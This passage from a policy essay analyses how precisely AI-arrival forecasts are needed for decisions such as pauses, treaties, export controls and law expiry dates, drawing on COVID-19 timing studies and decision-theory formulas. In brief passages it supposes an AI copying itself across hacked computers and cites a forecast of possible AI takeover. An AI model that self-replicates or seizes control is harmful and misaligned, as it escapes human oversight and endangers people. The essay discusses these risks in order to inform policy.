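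The figures that officials see are also out of date. In Talking Points Memo's *Fauci Raises Possibility Of ‘Very Severe’ Scenario As Coronavirus Cases Increase*, Fauci warned that in an outbreak "you're always behind where you think you are". The same applies to AI because companies can use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. If public models are three months behind internal ones and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the best internal models are about 1.8 times as capable on this measure as the best public ones.

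### How people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists have found that people are very bad at extrapolating exponential growth by intuition. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people number series and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to estimate later values. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value. If a series begins 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, the tenth number should be about 22,000, so these participants would have guessed less than 2,200. The errors were larger when growth was faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

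Later studies found that a short instruction can partly correct people's misjudgment of exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020, while COVID-19 was spreading quickly. Participants tended to think of the growth in cases as linear. Those who were told to avoid this mistake estimated faster growth and gave more support to social distancing, so misjudging the curve affected which policies people wanted.

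Saïd Business School's *What Covid-19 has taught us about exponential change* describes leaders who act too late and then overshoot. Legislators would repeat this pattern if they ignored AI for years and then rushed through a badly designed ban after an incident.

Campaigners also use this research to explain why people underestimate AI, as in PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*. It is a fair explanation of why someone who relies on intuition might be surprised. But a forecaster who fits a curve to data doesn't rely on intuition this way, and can easily make the opposite mistake of extending the curve too far. Participants in the experiments were also told, or could assume, that the growth would continue, whereas it is disputed whether AI's growth will.

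### What a week was worth in 2020

COVID-19 provides the best evidence of how much people lose by reacting late to exponential growth. The epidemiologist Nicholas Jewell told PBS in spring 2020 that people do not feel the power of such growth "until it's absolutely stunning". That April, he and his daughter Britta Jewell, also an epidemiologist, estimated in the New York Times that the United States could have prevented about 60% of deaths in the first wave by starting social distancing one week earlier, and about 90% by starting two weeks earlier.

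Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made a more detailed estimate in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They built a model of how the virus spread within and between US counties, and fitted it to reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements. They then reran it with the same fall in transmission starting earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%.

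The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

A simple calculation would have given an even higher estimate. If infections double every four days, a week's delay allows 1.75 doublings, so starting a week earlier should prevent about 70% of them. The detailed estimates are probably lower partly because many people had begun to stay at home before governments told them to. Relying only on the doubling time can therefore exaggerate the benefit of acting early, though here the benefit was still very large.

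The models also assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. The too-early-or-too-late argument gives us reason to doubt this. Fewer people might have followed the same rules if governments had imposed them a week sooner.

The benefit also depended on what happened next. People who avoided infection in the spring of 2020 could still catch the virus later, but doctors were learning to treat it and the first vaccines arrived at the end of the year. Delaying AI would also help if researchers made progress on safety in the meantime, which was Shulman's point about a pause.

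COVID-19 is a favorable example for people who extrapolate. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* repeats an analogy by the philosopher Will MacAskill about people who correctly predicted millions of infections when there were only about 300 cases outside China and the press was calling it too soon for alarm. A fair test of extrapolation would also include outbreaks that faded. When Leavitt spoke in 2007, he was worried about the H5N1 bird flu, which had infected more than 300 people and killed almost 200 of them. The next flu pandemic came two years later from a different strain and was milder than officials had feared. Much of what he recommended, such as better vaccine production, was useful against any strain, but closing schools in 2007 because of H5N1 would have been a mistake.

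### If the growth levels off

No exponential continues forever. A virus runs out of people to infect, as the New England Complex Systems Institute acknowledged in March 2020, and AI companies could run out of money, electricity or good training data. Growth then follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In the standard version, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up:

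growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. When the level is 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is 1% below r. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below r, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. People can therefore measure an S-curve carefully during its early years and still not know where it will flatten.

How much this matters depends on whether the ceiling is above or below the dangerous level. In the earlier example, the horizon is 27 hours and currently doubles every 3.6 months, and the dangerous level is 167 hours.

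| Ceiling on the time horizon | Time until 167 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months |
| 2,700 hours | 9.6 months |
| 270 hours | 12.5 months |
| 180 hours | 19 months |
| 160 hours | Never |

A ceiling only ten times today's level would delay the danger by three months, which is not enough for a law that takes two years to arrive in time, while a ceiling just below 167 hours would remove the danger. AI progress must level off eventually, but this is reassuring only if there is a reason to expect it soon.

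A commenter on *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* notes that guesses about when growth will flatten can be too early or too late by many orders of magnitude. The commenter usually meets a vocal minority who forget that growth will flatten at all and a larger group who think it is about to. OpenAI's models have already solved a famous problem about fluid flow that no person had solved, so human knowledge is not a hard ceiling for AI, at least in mathematics, though some people expect AI to stop near that level. AI that stopped at human level could still be dangerous if companies ran millions of copies.

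### What is growing

In a discussion transcribed by CEO Interviews, a participant objected to a comparison between AI and COVID-19, saying that whether AI is exponential depends on what you put on the vertical axis. The number of infected people grows exponentially and is close to what we care about, because each infection may make someone ill, whereas a time horizon is only the length of a task.

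Changing the axis can make the same progress look very different. A 1.6-hour horizon is 1% of a 167-hour horizon, but if we count doublings from a one-minute horizon, 1.6 hours is about halfway to 167. A legislator whose chart gives each doubling the same height would see in 2025 that AI had covered about half the distance, and starting work on a law that would take two years would not look absurd. The choice of axis doesn't change the warning time, but people who want governments to act early could make their case more easily by counting doublings.

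A more serious form of the objection is that danger may not follow the time horizon, however it is plotted. How much harm an AI can do also depends on who can use it, what it tries to do, and whether defenders improve as quickly as attackers. An AI that can work alone for a month might be harmless if it reliably does what people want. If an AI can copy itself, it might be dangerous even when it can work alone for only a day. The formulas give the date when a capability reaches a chosen level, but someone still has to show that this level is dangerous.

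Unlike a virus, AI also advances only while companies buy chips, pay researchers and train models. A company can stop training within days. If it allowed a month to stop, it could wait until a capability had reached 82% of the dangerous level, even at the faster pace. Companies could therefore safely wait for much clearer evidence than Congress could, if they recognised the danger and were willing to stop.

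This difference has limits, because one company's decision to stop does not stop its rivals, and existing models remain in use after training ends. Marginal Revolution raised concerns about the AI equivalent of a "lab leak" to the internet. An AI that could copy itself from one hacked computer to the next would spread without anyone building the copies, which would make it much more like a virus.

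### Amodei on the AI exponential

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress may need to pass a law, AI can go from an "amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

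He recalls that a few years ago, people who looked only at what AI could already do saw something like the latest consumer app, so it was hard to convince them that stronger rules made sense, as the 1% in the table would lead us to expect. But he admits that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety rules. He says a company with a rigid list of requirements is likely to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter very little, while the list leaves out some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

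Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei changed his mind about binding rules after Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that frontier AI could threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure. He wanted compulsory tests like those for aircraft, with government power to block a model's release. He also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year.

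In the same essay he warned against getting "ahead of ourselves", and advised governments to design policies for the dangers emerging today while laying the foundations for a faster response later. Under exponential growth, policies designed for today's dangers can quickly become outdated. If a law addresses the dangers of June 2026 and takes effect two years later, it will apply to models with a time horizon about 100 times longer, assuming the trend continues. His own position changed within months, from thinking in June that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" to calling for a slowdown by September. The foundations are more durable, because a regulator with adjustable powers doesn't need a new law each time the models change.

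### What the argument can justify

If nobody can time a reaction exactly, it will come too early or too late, and a legislator should compare the harm from each. That doesn't mean she should always act at once, since the computing power used in AI was already growing exponentially in 2005, when there was little case for a halt.

PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* grants that people might miss out on AI's benefits if a pause came too early, and that this has to be balanced against the risks of pausing too late. PauseAI thinks the chance of catastrophe soon is already large enough to justify a pause. It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the principle that, when a deadline is uncertain, one should act as if it will come as early as it could.

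Taken literally, that principle leaves no room for balancing, because the shortest possible time is nearly always very short. PauseAI's essay on superintelligence, written when Claude 3 was Anthropic's latest model, urged people to act on "the small chance that we could be months away". That was more than two years ago. The essay was right to call the chance small, but a legislator could have found the same sentence equally persuasive in any year, so she needs to know how small the chance is.

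PauseAI's better argument for starting early is that an early pause doesn't have to work perfectly. Suppose weak enforcement means that a pause only halves the speed of progress, which doubles the remaining time. A pause that starts 24 months before the danger then gains another 24 months, while one that starts 3.6 months before gains only 3.6. Months gained late may be worth more to safety researchers, as Shulman argues, but a government that expects weak enforcement has a good reason to start well before the critical period.

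Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, is more worried about acting too early. He told Wiblin that the wrong rules could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He holds this view even though he considers some form of superintelligence very likely within 20 years. Early rules that are hard to repeal can keep doing harm long after the danger they were meant to prevent has changed.

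Early warnings can also make later ones less effective. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, names this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm first, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. By the time the technology improves, people have learned not to take that alarm seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should not wait for an unmistakable warning, but the effect is equally a reason for campaigners to be careful about what they claim.

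Grace (2021), replying to Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, rejects the choice between acting before being convinced and waiting until it is too late. She thinks people should look for ways to free public judgement from the fear of embarrassment that keeps them from acting. The studies from March 2020 offer some support for this, because people who understood exponential growth better were more willing to accept restrictions before the worst had happened.

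## Decisions that a better forecast would change

A better forecast would help a legislator with a particular decision only if it could change her choice. If she would vote for a restriction whether dangerous AI were due in 2028 or 2035, she can vote for it today without a better forecast.

### The threshold probability

Suppose she can restrict AI now or wait and restrict it later. Her choice depends on three quantities:

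- p, the chance that danger comes before a later restriction could take effect
- B, the net gain from having acted in time, if danger does come that early
- C, the cost of having acted needlessly, if it doesn't

Compared with waiting, acting now has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive if

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If the chance of early arrival is above it, acting now is better than waiting. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so she doesn't have to express either of them in dollars or lives.

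Suppose acting in time would gain 20 times as much as acting needlessly would lose. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability that it is needed is above 1/21, or about 5%. Two forecasters who put that probability at 10% and 40% should both support acting now, so settling their dispute would not change the decision. If acting in time would gain only twice as much as acting needlessly would lose, the threshold is about 33%. The forecaster at 10% should then support waiting and the one at 40% should support acting, so the decision depends on whose forecast is better.

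In economics, the value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone obtains the information before deciding. The table gives this value for a legislator who finds the two forecasters equally believable and so puts p at 25%.

| | B = 20C | B = 2C |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold probability | 5% | 33% |
| Her choice today | Act | Wait |
| Value of learning which forecaster is right | 0 | 0.1C |
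| Value of knowing for certain whether danger comes early | 0.75C | 0.5C |

Certainty would be valuable in both cases, even where the forecasters' dispute is irrelevant. A legislator who puts p at 10% and B at 20C acts now, but has a 90% chance of acting needlessly and losing C. Perfect foresight would spare her that loss, so it is worth 0.9C to her.

Nobody can offer her that, but a good study might improve her estimate. Suppose the study is equally likely to raise it to 18% or lower it to 2%. At 18% she would still act. At 2% she would wait, and avoid an expected loss of 0.58C. The study is worth half of that, or 0.29C. But if she waits for the study, she loses about 0.2C for each percentage point that the delay adds to the chance of being too late, so a delay that adds more than about one and a half points isn't worth it. If the restriction is easy to repeal, she can avoid this problem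 by acting now and repealing it if the study lowers her estimate to 2%.

The formula needs an adjustment when a policy takes a long time to take effect. On the invented timeline, a law that takes two years would take effect at the end of 2028 if Congress starts work on it at the end of 2026, or at the end of 2029 if Congress starts a year later. Starting now rather than a year later makes a difference only if dangerous AI would arrive in 2029, which has a 10% chance. There is a 25% chance that it arrives before the law could take effect on either schedule. Alarming new evidence can therefore strengthen the case for a fast policy but weaken the case for a slow one, because more of the danger would come before the slow policy could take effect.

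### How large are the gain and the loss?

People disagree more about B and C than about dates. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with the stakes of underregulating it, and thinks that most badly designed rules would just slow AI down by accident. If B is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%. She also sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to start again for an extremely long time, and she thinks this worry is a poor reason not to stop when the danger is immediate.

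The blogger wolajacy (2026) has that worry in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. The post argues that AI is advancing quickly mainly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would break their confidence, and then only slow improvements in computer chips would drive progress. The post also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If C is twice B, the threshold rises to 67%. If someone thinks a pause would forfeit more than it saved even if danger came early, their B is negative, and no forecast could persuade them to support one.

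The argument about investors is a good reason to expect AI to recover slowly from a pause, but a weaker reason to expect it never to recover, since investors would still want the profits that first attracted them. Still, Grace's confidence that people would restart is also a forecast about politics, and it could be wrong.

Sarma and colleagues explain why people may underestimate C. If a government fails to prepare and something goes wrong, everyone can see the harm and whom to blame. The harm from premature rules is spread out and comes later, and "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". Like Narayanan, they warn that a possible catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. A legislator can partly guard against this by estimating C separately for each policy, since C differs between a reporting rule and a national halt.

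The threshold is a fraction of 1% on Grace's view and more than 50% on wolajacy's. Few serious disputes about timelines change p by that much, so a better forecast would rarely bring them to agree about a pause.

The formula also treats both choices as final, but neither has to be. Waiting lets a legislator see more evidence before she takes a step that is hard to undo, while preparing can create an option that waiting would lose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much such research would speed up progress, and that society might need the option to buy time. Because they asked for the tools and not for a pause, C is small and a very rough forecast is enough.

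### When a country can pause only for as long as its lead

A pause by one country or a few companies needs the most precise timing, because rivals keep going. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes his fallback if a global pause proves unattainable. The companies that take alignment most seriously would pause together for as long as they were ahead of the leading company outside the group. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and then, just before that company overtook them, release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Pausing at the last moment would let them do the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that is still racing.

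In an invented example, the leading companies would reach superintelligence in January 2028 and their rival six months later, so the leading companies could delay by up to six months without being overtaken.

- If they stop in October 2027, they spend the six months studying a model that is three months short of superintelligence.
- If they stop in January 2027, they spend the same six months on a model that is a year short of it, and learn less.
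- If they believe that superintelligence is due in January 2029 and plan to stop just before then, they build it without having paused at all.

The companies have to predict both their own date and their rival's to within a few months, and forecasts are not that accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take between six and 18. Even that rule, which he chose with hindsight, leaves a 12-month window, about as long as the US lead over China by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

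Measurements taken near the time can remove much of the need for a forecast, as they do in Shulman's argument for a late pause. A company can test its own best model every week, but it knows far less about a rival's, especially if the rival is in another country and has reasons to hide its progress. The length of the lead may therefore remain uncertain even when the danger is plain.

A short pause on a date fixed in advance is hard to time, even without rivals. The most likely year on the invented timeline is 2028, with a 15% chance, so a six-month pause in that year would have only about a 7% or 8% chance of covering the moment the AI would otherwise have arrived. The pause would have to run from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031 to have a 50% chance of covering it.

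### Plan A and Plan B

The AI Futures Project recommends one plan that needs hardly any precision in forecasts and a backup that needs a great deal. Its *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a scenario. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public so that countries can check on each other, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to the project's announcement of the scenario, it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

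The group chose these dates to make its story concrete. Its forecast is that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and it wants something like Plan A soon because it is unsure how much time remains. It makes sense to start negotiating now wherever in that range the date falls. An agreement in 2029 would be useless if superintelligence arrived in 2028, but learning the date would not give anyone a reason to start later unless it turned out to be far away.

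Plan A also requires no forecast of when the pause should end. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

The plan's lead time depends heavily on how long it would take to check that nobody was cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is optimistic about this because most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace others through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. If so, countries could set up inspections faster than they did for chemical weapons, which people can make in small plants. The remaining 1.5% of chips could still matter if a government gathered them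 in one secret project.

Lifland described the order of the plans on 1 December. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would move to Plan B, in which it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

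Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Plan B would therefore need a constantly updated estimate of the lead, accurate to within months. Overestimating the lead by six months could let China win the race, and underestimating it by six months would waste time that researchers badly needed.

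The lead also limits how long the talks under Plan A can last. If China would catch up in about a year, American negotiators have at most a year before the United States starts to lose its lead by pausing, and major arms treaties have usually taken longer to negotiate. Congress could vote for the initial pause without knowing when superintelligence would come, but it would need a good estimate of the lead to decide how long to continue the pause during the talks.

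### A strategy for one-year timelines

Forecasts matter most to people who must choose which policy to work on. In November, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, wrote that the median for superintelligence might be early 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. He concluded that there was a substantial chance that only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months could prevent a catastrophe. He saw three promising strategies for people without technical skills:

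- persuading AI companies to pause or slow down without waiting for governments
- persuading California to do it, by law or by executive order
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face happened within six months

He thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were working on plans unlikely to succeed in time. He wanted technical people outside the companies to lay the foundations for a pause, for example by measuring how far AI had automated AI research and how companies divided their computing power. Others would investigate incidents from inside the companies. He would also keep some people working on alignment, in case superintelligence came soon anyway.

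His list leaves out treaties, a large change of plan for anyone who had been working on one. The omission follows from how long laws and treaties take. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California took nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass even SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. The bill itself took only about eight months, so a stronger Californian law within a year is conceivable if legislators are already alarmed, but a treaty in that time is much harder to imagine.

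Jurkovic's advice would have been different nine months earlier. In his earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he added a note moving his median forecast to the end of 2029, because AI had progressed slightly slower in 2025 than he predicted. In November he added another note returning it to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. In those nine months, the time left until his median date fell from almost four years to just over one.

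A campaigner who followed these changes would have had a good reason to start a two-year project in February and abandon it in November. Elmore objected to such reversals when she argued that plans should not depend on every new forecast. But if the November forecast is right, abandoning the project is the better choice. The campaigner could reduce the damage from changing direction by choosing projects that are useful on several timelines. For example, gathering evidence about incidents would help both a company that wants to pause next spring and a negotiator in 2030.

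In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They had in mind governments building up expertise and the ability to test AI, which a government should do in either case. For Jurkovic, however, whether federal legislation can arrive in time depends on those three years. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations might not mature under the shortest credible timelines, which would be a serious consequence of the earlier date.

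*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an even shorter forecast from Paul Christiano, who sees a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. On that forecast, even a Californian law would probably come too late, and persuading the companies is the only one of Jurkovic's strategies with a good chance of working in time.

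### Work that pays off late

Training researchers, founding an institute or developing new ways to check a treaty may take five years or more. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people give up on such projects too easily. He had thought he didn't have time to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have a real impact. But he saw only a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

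His reasoning gives a simple rule. Suppose a slow project would be k times as valuable as a quick one if it finished in time, and worthless otherwise. It remains the better choice as long as the chance that AI arrives first is below

1 − 1/k

On Ord's forecast, a five-year project is the better choice if it is more than 1.25 times as valuable as the quick one. For someone who sees a 75% chance of AI arriving within five years, it must be more than four times as valuable. The rule slightly favours the quick project because it ignores the chance that AI arrives before even that project is finished.

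People choosing such projects need only a rough estimate of the chance that advanced AI will arrive within about five years. Raising the estimate from 20% to 30% would change few of their choices, but raising it from 20% to 75% would change many. That larger gap is about the size of the one between Ord's forecast and this November's forecasts of earliest arrival. A funder who can't tell which forecast is right can support some slow projects and some quick ones. Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early arrival, but he suspected that specialists in AI risk might already be betting on it too heavily. He wrote this before METR's report on Anthropic, which makes a large bet on early arrival look more reasonable.

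Another reason to prefer quick work is that few people work on AI safety and governance now, so each extra person probably achieves more than they would in ten years, when the field may be crowded. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

### Export controls

Whether export controls help at all can depend on when transformative AI arrives. The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. If transformative AI comes soon, China will have fewer chips during the years that matter. If it comes in 2035, Ord points out, the controls may have backfired by giving China a strong incentive to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines.

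Suppose the controls help until the end of 2031 and harm US interests after that, and that the gain and the loss are equally large. The controls are then worthwhile only if AI is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2031. On the invented timeline, the chance is exactly 50%. The forecaster in the first section whose median is 2036 would oppose the controls, and someone with a median of 2029 would support them. These people could all agree about a two-year law and still disagree about chip controls, because the decision on chips depends more on the middle of the distribution than on the early part.

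It is also uncertain when Chinese chips will catch up, and controls can change. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the US lead over China to give governments more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. Extending the lead is low-regret only if advanced AI arrives before China's chip industry matures, or if the government is willing to revise the controls once they stop working.

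### Who will be in office, and when a law should expire

Anyone who gives a president or an agency new powers over AI has to think about who will use them. Using a distribution that Kokotajlo published before this autumn's evidence, Ord calculated the chance that transformative AI would arrive in each presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
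| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later, or never | 24% |

The next term was the most likely, but a campaigner who planned only for it would have had an almost two-thirds chance of being wrong. The AI Futures Project's November forecast makes the current term considerably more likely. With a forecast accurate to within four years, campaigners would know which administration to try to win over, as Elmore's critic hoped. Forecasters cannot offer that, so legislators have good reason to write powers they would be willing to see either party use.

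Legislators need a similarly precise forecast to choose an expiry date. Suppose a law restricting AI takes effect at the start of 2028 and expires after five years. On the invented timeline, there is a 10% chance that the AI arrives before the law starts, a 44% chance that it arrives while the law is in force, and a 46% chance that it arrives later or never. Extending the law to ten years would raise the chance that the AI arrives while it is in force only to about 61%. Legislators can avoid guessing by requiring a vote on renewal, but they must then trust a future Congress to hold the vote in time.

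### Why the 10% date may be more useful than the median

People usually summarise a timeline by its median. Some campaigners argue that policymakers should instead set the deadline for preventing a catastrophe at the date by which advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving. Engineers similarly design flood walls for rare floods rather than average ones.

There is a mathematical case for this. Suppose that each year by which a restriction comes too late does an amount of harm b, and that each year by which it comes too early does an amount c. The date that minimises the expected harm is the one by which the chance of arrival is

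c / (b + c)

The target date for a restriction can be calculated in the same way as the threshold probability. The median forecast date is the right target only if each year the restriction is late does as much harm as each year it is early. If each year late is nine times as bad, the right target is the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance that advanced AI has arrived. The calculation is only a guide because it assumes that harm grows with each year of delay, and a catastrophe that kills everyone is equally bad whether it comes one year or two years before the restriction.

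When a legislator needs to start work on a policy depends heavily on which forecast date they aim for. The invented timeline gives a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, and its median arrival date is the end of 2031. If a policy takes two years to bring in, a legislator who aims for the median can start at the end of 2029, but one who aims for the 10% date should have started at the end of 2025.

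Forecasters may also agree more closely about the 10% date than about the median. The first two forecasts in this table come from Ord's essay, and the third comes from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | 10% date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2030 |
| Ord: transformative AI | About 2029 | 2038 |
| AI researchers: machines better than people at every task | 2027 | 2047 |

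The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but the medians are 17 years apart, while the 10% dates are only about two years apart. Someone who believes current methods can never produce such AI would give a later 10% date than any of these.

If the forecast is right, there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will not have arrived by the 10% date. Ord warns that people may then dismiss whoever named the date, so a politician who uses it should present it as a date to be ready for. The 10% date also doesn't suit every policy. If the benefit of restricting AI in time would be only twice the harm of restricting it needlessly, a legislator who used that date would act too early.

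All three 10% dates are so close that a treaty started today would probably miss them. A legislator who wants a treaty and accepts the 10% date as her deadline should therefore start at once, and a more precise forecast would not change that.

### Which decisions need which forecast

Sarma and colleagues think better forecasting is still worth paying for, even though they advise governments not to rely on a particular date. Officials can use the measurements behind a forecast to decide what to watch, distinguish real progress from flaws in the tests, and recognize when to reconsider a policy based on a long or short timeline. For many of the decisions in the table below, these measurements would be more useful than a narrower range of arrival dates.

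| Decision | Precision needed | Are present forecasts good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce reporting and testing rules | Decades: a real chance that dangerous AI comes within a few decades | Yes |
| Start on a treaty and ways to verify it | Decades: a real chance within 10 to 20 years | Yes |
| Restrict AI now, if B is 20 times C | Whether p is above about 5% | Yes, for most forecasters |
| Restrict AI now, if B is twice C | Whether p is above about 33% | No, forecasters fall on both sides |
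| Time a pause by one country or a few companies | Months, for both the danger and the rivals' progress | No, though measurements near the time could help |
| Schedule a single six-month pause | Months | No |
| Switch to campaigns that can succeed within a year | One or two years | Disputed since November |
| Fund research or institutions that take five years to pay off | Years: a rough chance of arrival within five years | Partly, and funding both slow and quick work reduces the need |
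| Keep or drop export controls on chips | Years: arrival before or after China's chip industry catches up | No |
| Choose an expiry date for a law | Years | No, but a renewal vote reduces the need |
| Plan for a particular president | Four-year terms | Only as a chance for each term |
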